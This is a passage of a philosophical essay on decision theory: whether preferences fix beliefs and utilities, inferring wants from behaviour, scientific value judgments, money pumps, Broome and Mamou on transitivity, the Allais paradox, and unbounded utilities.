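On the second description he is more hopeful, but money would matter four times as much to him if she died, perhaps because he would have to raise their children alone. Only the product of credence and utility in each state affects his choices, so we can replace his credences with any other nonzero credences and adjust the utilities to compensate.

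Watching how he responds to evidence doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose a scan gives a result that is twice as likely if the operation is going to succeed. His credence in success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on the first description, and from 4/5 to 8/9 on the second. The products for success and failure become 2/3 and 1/3 on the first description, and 5/9 and 5/18 on the second. Both pairs are in a two-to-one ratio, so his bets are still the same on both descriptions.

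Savage's theorem yields a unique set of credences, but only by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. In his reply to Aumann, Savage conceded that this was a serious difficulty. He suggested describing consequences more fully, so that "100 pounds with my wife alive" and "100 pounds as a widower" are different consequences. This resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of the penicillin and the black hole. But Savage's theory also requires preferences among acts that combine any consequence with any state. Mr. Smith would have to rank an act that gives him his wife in good health if the operation kills her. Savage was willing to contemplate such acts, but nobody can offer one to Mr. Smith and see whether he takes it.

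Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility depend on events, accept that the credences are then not unique, and give an economic reason for selecting one set. Baccelli discusses another of their proposals, which uses preferences that go beyond actual choices, and argues that any complete solution must do the same. For instance, we might ask Mr. Smith whether he would rather receive a prize if his wife lives or if she dies, supposing he knew that her operation had exactly a one-half chance of success. If he prefers the second, money would matter more to him if she died, and we can allow for this when we interpret his real bets.

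Choices alone don't separate beliefs from utilities, but people could still have both, separately. A surgeon who gives an operation an 80 percent chance of success will tell his wife something different from one who gives it 50 percent, and he will be more surprised if the patient dies. Failing to separate them by choices alone is a serious problem only for someone who thinks that having a utility function just means choosing in a certain way.

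### The same preferences from a different angle

Beliefs and values can mix more thoroughly in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument about desire and belief. Values in this theory are averages weighted by credences, so a person's values change when her credences do, as Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. He suggests removing the effect of her beliefs by looking only at the values she gives to the most specific propositions.

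Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, explains why even this may not isolate what she wants. He develops an observation that Nesov made in 2009 and that Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker had made earlier. Draw each event $E$ as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its credence $P(E)$ and whose vertical coordinate is $Q(E) = P(E)V(E)$, the credence times the value. The value is then the slope of the arrow, and the person prefers events with steeper upward slopes. If we rotate the whole diagram by an angle $\theta$, the new coordinates are

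$$P' = P\cos\theta - Q\sin\theta, \qquad Q' = P\sin\theta + Q\cos\theta$$

As long as every arrow still points to the right, the slopes stay in the same order and every preference stays the same, even though the credences and values have both changed.

In Demski's example, a traveller is at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely and doesn't yet know which way she will go. The table gives her credences and values before and after rotating the diagram by 30 degrees and rescaling the credences to add up to 1.

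| | Golden city | Bandits | Village | Swamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value before | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Credence after | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Value after | 3.73 | −0.27 | 1.51 | 0.06 |

Going left has a value of 0.25 before the rotation and 0.97 after it, while going right has a value of −0.25 before and 0.29 after, so she goes left on both descriptions. But on the second, she treats her choice as evidence about the world, with a credence in Left World of about 25 percent if she goes left and 69 percent if she goes right. The larger difference between the two paths in Left World, 4 instead of 2, makes up for this. The rotation also does more than change the scale on which the four outcomes are valued. It moves the village from three quarters of the way between the worst outcome and the best to less than halfway.

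We can't always rotate the diagram. Demski notes that only one direction can represent credence if the person's values have no upper or lower limit. So whether her preferences determine her credences depends on whether there is a limit to how good or bad things can be for her, which seems odd.

Demski concludes that probability and utility may be "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation." He finds it somewhat natural to treat a probability as a measure of how much someone cares about what happens in a given world. Several readers objected. One preferred to begin with rules for coherent belief, which don't mention preferences, and bring in utility later. Another argued that the traveller may simply think her path has no bearing on which world she is in, which would rule out the second description. Demski admitted that the connection between her choice and the world is weird,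 but thought it was "cheating" to exclude it with axioms such as Savage's.

The second reader seems to be right about real travellers. If we asked this traveller whether turning left was a sign that she was in Right World, she would say no. Her credences can also be more or less accurate. If many people made this journey, the golden city would be there for some proportion of those who turned left, perhaps about half or about a quarter. The mathematics can't take such facts into account because it starts only from preferences.

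Both descriptions give the same verdict, "it is better to go left", so its truth can still be relative to a probability function and a utility function taken together. But if Ana's preferences were the only evidence there was, we couldn't say which utility function was hers. A statement such as "Ana gives a collapse a weight of 500" would then not state an ordinary fact about her psychology.

Standard decision theory lets a person learn facts but keeps her values fixed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the same framework to people who refine their values. They prove a result about refining values that parallels theorems about the value of information. They also show that when several people refine their values, a conflict in which one side can gain only if the other loses typically becomes one in which both can gain. Ana might refine her values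 by realizing that she had given the same weight to a collapse at rush hour as to one at night on an empty bridge. This resembles learning, but it need not mean that her earlier weighting was false.

### Strange wants or bad planning

A man keeps pressing his hand against a hot stove. He may want pain and be good at getting it, he may want comfort and reliably pick the worst way to get it, or he may want nothing and this is just what his body does. An instrumentalist would call him irrational under the second description but not the first, and would have nothing to assess under the third.

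*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that his behavior can't settle the matter, even if we know what he would do in every possible situation. The paper is about computer programs that infer what people want by observing them. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores each act in each situation from −1 to 1, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies an act for every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

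Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. Let $R_\pi$ give a score of 1 to whatever the man would do and 0 to everything else. Then three very different agents behave exactly as he does:

- one that always takes the act with the highest score on $R_\pi$;
- one that always takes the act with the *lowest* score on $-R_\pi$;
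- one whose reward is always 0, and which has the policy built in.

A program meant to help him has no safe option, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest possible loss.

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can compute the man's policy in one easy step from any pair that fits it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three artificial agents, so all three are among the simplest descriptions of the man. We can also reverse the sign of any reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens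 the program, so "he wants comfort and is fairly good at getting it" is about as simple as "he wants misery and is fairly bad at getting it."

They also argue that a sensible description of a human being is more complex than the artificial ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, people offer more or less for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to specify what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible." The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible description could be the shortest. But the result about reversed signs holds in any language that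 can express the reversal briefly, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether the man wants pain.

Some proposed repairs change the measure of simplicity. Counting the time a program takes to run makes little difference, because one can rewrite the artificial agents to run almost as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three agents above, but it would still allow an agent that combines two of them, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

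The man's words are part of his behavior, so asking him doesn't by itself show what he wants. If he shouts that he hates this, the agent that wants nothing will shout it too, because its built-in policy includes the shouting. We can learn from what he says only if we assume that he is usually sincere, which is an excellent assumption but not one that his behavior proves. We make the same assumption when we ask Mr. Smith about his wife's chances.

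We could also look at how the behavior comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. She wants opposite results in the two cases but acts the same way. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

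This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled. Still, it seems right to look at what produces the behavior, because that is where we would find out whether the man at the stove really wants pain. We shouldn't expect to find it in a list of his acts.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, since people often agree about what others want. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is partly misleading, because whether the man wants pain is a factual question. It fits better when a claim about what someone "really wants" is partly a value judgment. For example, someone who says that a smoker really wants to quit may be siding with one of the smoker's inclinations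 against another.

If we assume that people usually want intelligible things, we will nearly always explain the man at the stove by illness, confusion or some further aim, so it will be hard to find a convincing example of someone who wants agony for its own sake. This doesn't show that wanting agony would be irrational. But a Humean who says "he isn't irrational, he just wants pain" is also claiming more than the man's behavior shows, and needs as much evidence as someone who says that he wants comfort and is making a mistake.

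### How sure is sure enough

Even when we know what people believe and want, some of their apparently factual judgments depend on both. Ben and Ana may both give a bridge a 90 percent chance of standing, yet Ben may tell the council that it will stand and Ana may refuse to accept this, because their preferences differ.

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that science is full of value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and how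 they had decided that this was sure enough.

Rudner gives no formula, but one follows from expected utility. Let $F$ be the cost of accepting the hypothesis if it is false, $M$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and $p$ its probability. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)F < pM$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it requires only a probability above 0.5. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the probability must be above 0.99. For Ana, wrongly trusting the bridge means a loss of 480, which is the 500 for a collapse minus the 20 that the council saved, and wrongly distrusting it means a loss of 20. Her threshold is therefore 480/(480 + 20) = 0.96. Ben's is 80/100 = 0.8. A probability of 0.9 is enough for him but not for her.

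Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He considers the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus. It might be probable enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inoculate children. No single decision to accept or reject it suits both of them, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each weigh how bad a mistake would be.

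Rudner had anticipated this reply. He says that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has made another value judgment. Jeffrey answers that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, though he considers the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admits that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

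Rudner seems to confuse having a credence with accepting a claim about it. Ines can be 60 percent confident of rain without having reached any conclusion about her own confidence. But his objection is stronger when a scientist has to write something down. She must decide when to stop checking her calculations and how precise a figure to give, and these decisions can reasonably depend on how bad an error would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by generalizing his assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results. If an advisory panel allows only the words "likely" and "very likely," for example, someone has to choose between them. Wavell objects that Rudner's argument covers only applied science, because it doesn't show that ethical considerations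 play any role in accepting a hypothesis purely to advance knowledge.

In all of these cases, the stakes affect what someone should do, such as accept a hypothesis, publish a figure or go on testing, but not whether the vaccine contains live virus or how strongly the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Rudner's argument therefore doesn't undermine the distinction between facts and utilities, but it is a good reason to ask which consequences of error were weighed in making a statement such as "the vaccine is safe."

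### Whether a whale is a fish

Goals may also affect the categories people use to state facts. In an essay broadcast by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), Scott Alexander argues that the ancient Hebrews were not wrong to call a whale a fish, and would not have been wrong even if they had known the genome of every sea creature. A king with one ministry for the sea and another for livestock would have good reason to put whales under the ministry for the sea.

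Zack Davis disagrees. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, he takes up the argument that a category including dolphins and fish may have been good enough for sailors, but that people who learned more about animals could see what it missed. If we know only that dolphins belong with the fish, we will rightly expect them to have fins and a streamlined body, but wrongly expect them to have gills and probably to lay eggs. He also considers the objection that grouping animals by descent, rather than by the features that matter to most people, is itself an arbitrary choice.

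Both seem partly right. Our goals determine which features we care about, but not which animals share them. Like Fred's claim about the woman on the magazine cover, "a whale is a fish" becomes factual once we add what it leaves out, in this case which similarities count.

But this doesn't mean people can draw categories however they like. Suppose engineers call a bridge "sound" if its chance of collapse is below 4 percent. A town that cares less about collapses could reasonably draw the line at 20 percent, and the word would still help people predict which bridges will fall. If the council instead calls its bridge sound to pay less for insurance, the bridge will be just as likely to collapse, and anyone who relies on the word will make worse predictions.

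## What consistency can and cannot rule out

People who refuse to call a man irrational for wanting agony will often call him irrational for having inconsistent preferences. John Broome calls them moderate Humeans in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Extreme Humeans think that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think that reason forbids some combinations. For example, they think it is irrational to prefer the act whose result one likes less, if one doesn't care about the acts themselves, or to break certain rules of consistency, such as transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences. They generally take these rules from the axioms of decision theory.

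In Broome's example, Maurice is choosing a holiday. He prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. None of these preferences is strange on its own, so a moderate Humean has to explain what is wrong with having all three. The usual explanation is that Maurice will pay for a series of swaps that returns him to the option he started with.

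### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home. A travel agent offers him a mountaineering trip instead for 1 unit of money, and he accepts because he prefers it. He then pays another unit to go to Rome instead, and a third to stay at home. He now has his original plan and 3 fewer units, and the agent can repeat the trades. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) separates two steps, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that philosophers have disputed both. The first step assumes that each of Maurice's preferences is worth a unit to him, that he accepts every swap he prefers without looking ahead, and that his preferences don't change as he gets poorer. It also assumes that staying at home is the same outcome at the end as at the start. The pump works only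 on cycles of strict preference. If Maurice preferred home to Rome but was indifferent between Rome and the mountains, and between the mountains and home, his preferences would still be intransitive, but he would have a reason to make only one of the three swaps.

Maurice might see what is coming and refuse the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight doesn't protect him. Their pump works on people who use backward induction, which means working out what one would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. Here is a pump of this type for Maurice:

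- On Monday he can pay 1 unit to stay at home for certain, or wait.
- On Tuesday he can book Rome, or wait.
- On Wednesday he must go mountaineering or stay at home, and staying at home is free.

On Wednesday he would go mountaineering, so on Tuesday he would book Rome rather than wait. Waiting on Monday therefore leads to Rome, and he would rather pay 1 unit to stay at home. He ends up paying for something he could have had free by waiting twice.

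Critics of an earlier money pump objected that backward induction requires people to trust that they will be rational in the future, even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this objection by using problems in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the sequence.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the fullest current defense of this approach. For gambles with finitely many possible results, expected utility theory follows from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires these axioms, and he considers the arguments compelling for the first three. He claims less for continuity, which guarantees, for instance, that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok.

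Even if the pump works, Maurice may ask why he should mind the loss. He prefers being at home with the 3 units to being at home without them. But he also prefers the mountains with 1 unit fewer to home with all 3, Rome with 2 fewer to the mountains with 1 fewer, and home with 3 fewer to Rome with 2 fewer. So the pump has only added a fourth outcome to his cycle. If he saw nothing wrong with the original cycle, it is unclear why this one should persuade him to change his preferences.

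This objection seems right about the pump, which makes the conflict in Maurice's preferences easier to see but doesn't give him a reason he could accept while ignoring that conflict. But even if all three holidays are on offer at once, with no travel agent and no fee, he will prefer another available holiday to whichever one he takes. That is a serious defect in preferences that are supposed to guide choice.

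Completeness is more doubtful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that people who violate an axiom will lose money. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in the army against a career in the church. She isn't indifferent either, because a slightly higher army salary wouldn't decide the matter. She might trade the better-paid army post for the church, then the church for the ordinary army post, and end up worse off than she began. But she can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. A defender of completeness can object that this rule makes her choices depend on options she no longer has. That may be a fault, but it doesn't make her exploitable. If her policy is rational, a person can be consistent and still have no single utility function.

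### Maurice's way out

Maurice has another defense, which is that he has no cycle at all. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs it from Broome's work. Maurice thinks that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. So "home" is the name of two outcomes, and he ranks the four outcomes like this:

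1. home, after refusing Rome;
2. Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. home, after refusing the mountains.

This ranking is transitive. Sometimes such a defense is clearly correct. Mamou borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but a small apple over a big one. Nobody would call the guest irrational, because taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host the small one, but not when it leaves the orange.

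Broome worries that anyone can use this defense. Three holidays make three pairs, and each holiday appears in two of them. If "Rome when the alternative is home" always counts as a different outcome from "Rome when the alternative is the mountains," there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so the three choices can't violate it, whatever they are. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

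Broome considers two ways to give transitivity some force again. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If fear of looking cowardly isn't a good enough reason, Maurice has only one outcome called "home," and his preferences form a cycle again. The second lets him distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no rational ground for preferring either. If he must be indifferent between the two homes, his preferences are again inconsistent, because his ranking places one home above the other.

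The whole argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If any difference between outcomes may count, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
2. To rule out some patterns, reason must forbid people to treat certain outcomes as different, or require them to be indifferent between them.
3. Either way, reason forbids certain preferences, such as a preference for one home over the other, whatever else the person wants.
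4. A Humean can't accept that reason forbids any preference by itself.
5. So a Humean can't accept that transitivity rules out any pattern of choices.

In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean." His conclusion is about what he calls practical preferences, which are between things a person could actually choose between. Maurice's ranking also commits him to an impractical preference, for home after refusing Rome over home after refusing the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because he would have to have refused a different thing in each case. Transitivity connects this preference to his others, but if he may have any impractical preferences he likes, he can always find some that make his practical ones consistent.

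The argument casts doubt on the compromise view that people can rationally want anything for its own sake as long as their preferences don't form a cycle. It doesn't show that wanting agony is irrational, because a critic of Hume might forbid only trivial distinctions, such as caring whether one's holiday begins on an even date.

### Nothing, and nothing after giving up a million

The same problem arises for independence, the axiom that the French economist Allais criticized in 1953. In a common version of his example, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The table shows the prizes for four gambles, in millions of dollars.

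| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they would rather have a certain million than take even a small risk of getting nothing. But they choose D over C because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. This combination violates independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

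Let $u(x)$ be the utility of winning $x$ million. Choosing A over B requires

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing D over C requires exactly the reverse. So no utility function for money fits both choices. Savage reported that he had at first made the same choices himself, and that he changed his mind after laying the gambles out as numbered tickets. Allais thought that the choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

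Someone who wants to keep both the choices and the axiom can do what Maurice did. Ticket 1 pays nothing in B and nothing in D. But a person who draws it after choosing B has thrown away a certain million, and will perhaps regret this for the rest of her life. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, a million has 1, five million has 1.3, and winning nothing after giving up a certain million has −3. Then:

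- A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.99;
- C is worth 0.11, and D is worth 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13.

She chooses A and D, and maximizes expected utility both times. If regret would really make her so miserable, this seems a fair description of what is at stake for her. But suppose she expects no regret and simply counts the two zeros as different outcomes. If any difference may count, she is still consistent, and so is everyone else who violates independence. If we say she has no good reason to distinguish between the zeros, we are judging what she may care about for its own sake.

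### Letting people decide which differences count

James Dreier has more reason than most to resist Broome's conclusion, because he finds Humean views of practical rationality attractive and thinks that if they are right, decision theory must play a very large part in them (*Rational preference*, 1996). According to Mamou, he replies that Maurice's own desires can determine which differences count. On this view, Maurice's preferences are rational if he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about how that choice relates to that particular alternative. They are irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but has no such concern.

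Dreier's test is to ask Maurice to imagine an impossible choice between going mountaineering and staying at home as someone who has refused only Rome. If he would choose home, he really does distinguish staying at home after refusing Rome from staying at home after refusing mountaineering. The test restores some force to transitivity without forbidding any desire.

Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves cities. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. She would still rather ski than stay at home after refusing Rome, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou adds that a revised test would have to check every preference of this sort, and doubts that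 people must consider so many impossible choices to count as rational.

Mauricette shows that Dreier has to apply the test to all the options, because she divides Rome in two rather than home. This doesn't seem fatal. To be rational, ordinary people need only have desires that in fact fit together. They needn't run through a list of impossible choices, just as they needn't check all their beliefs for contradictions.

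Even if we accept Dreier's reply, every pattern of choices is permissible for someone with suitable desires, so we can call Maurice inconsistent only if we know what he cares about. As with Mr. Smith's bets, we can't learn this from his choices. Economists who define preference by choice therefore can't use Dreier's reply, but a Humean about reasons has no obvious need to define it that way.

Mamou prefers a different reply. Decision theorists begin with a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and only then ask whether the preferences are consistent. Maurice can offer a description with three outcomes or one with four, but he can't say that both are complete. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. Decision theory doesn't settle which is complete, so Mamou thinks Broome has asked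 it to answer a question outside its scope.

His other example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as "400 people will die," most prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, which the axioms don't establish.

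Mamou is right that the axioms don't determine how to describe a choice. But Broome's question then arises earlier, when we decide whether a description is complete. Whether it is complete depends either on what the agent cares about, as Dreier thinks, or on what it is reasonable to care about, as Broome thinks. Mamou acknowledges that a general argument against Humeans might still succeed at this stage.

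### Whether Humean preferences have a measure

Describing outcomes very finely also creates a problem for utility functions. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that if preferences are what Humeans take them to be, no utility function can measure them. He considers three states of mind that a preference might be: liking one thing more than another, choosing it over the other, and judging it to be better.

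Likings don't produce a single ranking, because each one responds to only part of what a thing is like. You may like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and it isn't irrational to do both. So you can like seeing him both more and less than staying in, depending on which trait you are responding to.

Choices depend on what else is available. Wedgwood illustrates this with careers in the army and the church. If these are the only options, a rational person may regard both as eligible and pick either. If we add an army post that pays $500 more, the ordinary army post is no longer eligible, but the church still is. She now chooses the church over the ordinary army post, though before she could have picked either. No utility function can rank the church above the ordinary army post in one situation and not in the other.

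Wedgwood argues that treating "the army when a better-paid army post is available" as a separate outcome, as someone might in reply, undermines the theorem that was supposed to provide the utility function. Like Savage's theory in Mr. Smith's case, the proof needs outcomes that can be prizes in many different lotteries. If each outcome belongs to just one choice, most of those lotteries don't exist. For example, "home after refusing Rome" can't be a prize for someone who was never offered Rome.

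That leaves judgments about what is better. Wedgwood, like Broome in his reply to Lewis, distinguishes how sure a person is that something is better from how much better she thinks it is, and concludes that expected goodness should guide her. Expectations of goodness do satisfy the axioms of decision theory. But the theory then relies entirely on beliefs about what is good to guide her, so it is no longer Humean.

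The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that these three answers are the only ones. Ines cares about staying dry and about having her hands free, and she can weigh one against the other without asking which is better in any sense that would apply to Tom. The result is more settled than a liking, but it doesn't have to be a belief about goodness. Daniel Hausman makes a proposal of this kind, describing preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. Wedgwood says that Hausman never makes clear how these differ from value judgments. A Humean can answer that they consist in wanting something more, all things considered, rather than believing that it is better.

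Wedgwood's point about lotteries is harder to avoid. A Humean who lets Maurice divide his outcomes whenever he likes can't also rely on the standard theorems to give him a utility function. The theorems also require people to rank infinitely many prospects, which no one has done. Some decision theorists therefore require only that a person's actual preferences could be extended to a complete and consistent ranking. There may be many such rankings, each with its own utility function, so "A is better than B" could be true relative to some of the functions that fit the person's preferences and false relative to others.

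### Caring without limit

Money pumps and the problem of Maurice concern how preferences fit together, not what they are about. But the mathematics may rule out at least one thing that people seem to want for its own sake, namely more of something good without limit.

The St Petersburg gamble is the oldest example of the difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, and $2^k$ dollars if it happens on the $k$th. The expected payment is

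$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much for the ticket. The usual solution is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the utility of a prize is the number of times we must double $1 to reach it, the ticket has an expected utility of only 2, the same as a sure $4. But the problem returns if the prizes grow faster. If we pay $2^{2^k}$ dollars, the expected utility is infinite again. Only an upper limit on utility rules out every gamble of this kind.

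Such a limit is easy to accept for money but harder to accept for life. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised from an argument by Wei Dai. You choose between probably living for $10^{10^{10}}$ years and almost certainly dying, with a 1 in $10^{1000}$ chance of living unimaginably longer. Most people would choose the first option however long a life the second offered.

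But we can get from the first offer to the second in small steps. Suppose your chance of survival starts at 80 percent, and each step reduces it by one part in a million in return for a vastly longer life. Each step looks like a good bargain. After about 2.3 billion of them, your chance of survival is down to 1 in $10^{1000}$. If $u(L)$ is the utility of living for $L$ years and dying at once has a utility of 0, you should exchange $L$ for a longer life $L'$ whenever

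$$0.999999 \times u(L') > u(L)$$

If utility has no upper limit, some $L'$ always satisfies this. If it has a limit $M$, you should stop once $u(L)$ reaches $0.999999M$, because no life is then long enough to justify another step. steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that to reject the near-certain death, one must apparently either give up maximizing expected utility or accept a limit. Yudkowsky has been reluctant to accept a limit, saying that he loves life without limit and that the utility function is not up for grabs.

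The philosopher Vann McGee found a more direct problem in 1999. A person with unbounded utilities can face a series of bets, each of which she considers favorable, that together are certain to lose. A simple version again uses a coin tossed until it lands heads, with amounts in units of utility.

| Bet | She loses | She wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3, if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
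| 2 | 4, if it is on toss 2 | 9, if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10, if it is on toss 3 | 21, if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The series continues in the same way. If the first heads is on toss 2, she wins 3 on the first bet and loses 4 on the second. If it is on toss 3, she wins 9 and loses 10. Whenever the first heads comes, she ends up 1 unit worse off. Any finite number of bets would leave her a chance of a large win at the end, so the trap requires infinitely many bets, and therefore stakes that grow without limit. Even if no real person will ever face such a series, it is odd for someone whose preferences are supposed to be consistent to approve every part of a package that she must reject as a whole.

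Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs reach a similar conclusion without an infinite series of bets in *Infinite Prospects* (2021). Suppose Rosa values each extra dollar as much as the last. She and a friend each hold a St Petersburg ticket, and each ticket has its own coin. Rosa wouldn't pay $1 to exchange tickets now, since they are equally good. But once she learns what her ticket pays, she will want to exchange it, because any prize is finite and her friend's ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. She knows this in advance, so by her present preferences she would do better not to find out. Russell and Isaacs show that people like Rosa will reject expert advice and pay to avoid information. They also violate a version of independence that covers gambles with infinitely many possible results.

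Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that Rosa's problem can arise even for people who don't maximize expected utility. For example, a gamble might give +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we group the results in pairs from the beginning, +1 with −3 and +9 with −27, every pair is a bad bet, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. But if we set the +1 aside and pair −3 with +9 and −27 with +81, every part is a good bet, so the gamble seems better than nothing. Christiano's proof needs only outcomes that keep getting more than twice as important, and the principle that a gamble made up entirely of bad parts is bad and one made up entirely of good parts is good.

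A rule that looks like pure consistency may forbid people to care without limit. Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's axioms also do this, since they allow only bounded utilities. Someone who thinks each life saved matters as much as the last would have to accept that, beyond some number, further lives matter less and less to her choices.

A moderate Humean can accept this without giving up much. Caring without limit is a pattern across infinitely many preferences, and ruling it out still leaves people free to want any particular outcome more than any other. People who want to keep unbounded utilities can instead reject the principles for infinite gambles. The four axioms Gustafsson defends apply only to gambles with finitely many results and are compatible with unbounded utilities.

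### Wanting not to maximize

Some people want to be less calculating for its own sake. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz considers an extreme form of this wish, a basic desire not to maximize expected utility. If a person has no other basic desire and knows this for certain, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility, so she maximizes it whatever she does and can never get what she wants.

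The difficulty is worse if she also wants something ordinary. Suppose having an apple is worth 1 to her, a banana is worth nothing, and choosing an option that maximizes expected utility costs her 2. She has to choose between an apple and a banana, and there are three possibilities:

- If only the apple maximizes expected utility, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the banana is worth 0, so the banana is better.
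- If only the banana does, the apple is worth 1 and the banana is worth −2, so the apple is better.
- If both do, the apple is worth −1 and the banana is worth −2, so the apple is better and they don't both maximize.

Every possibility contradicts itself. Schwarz concludes that at least one of her options can't have a well-defined expected utility.

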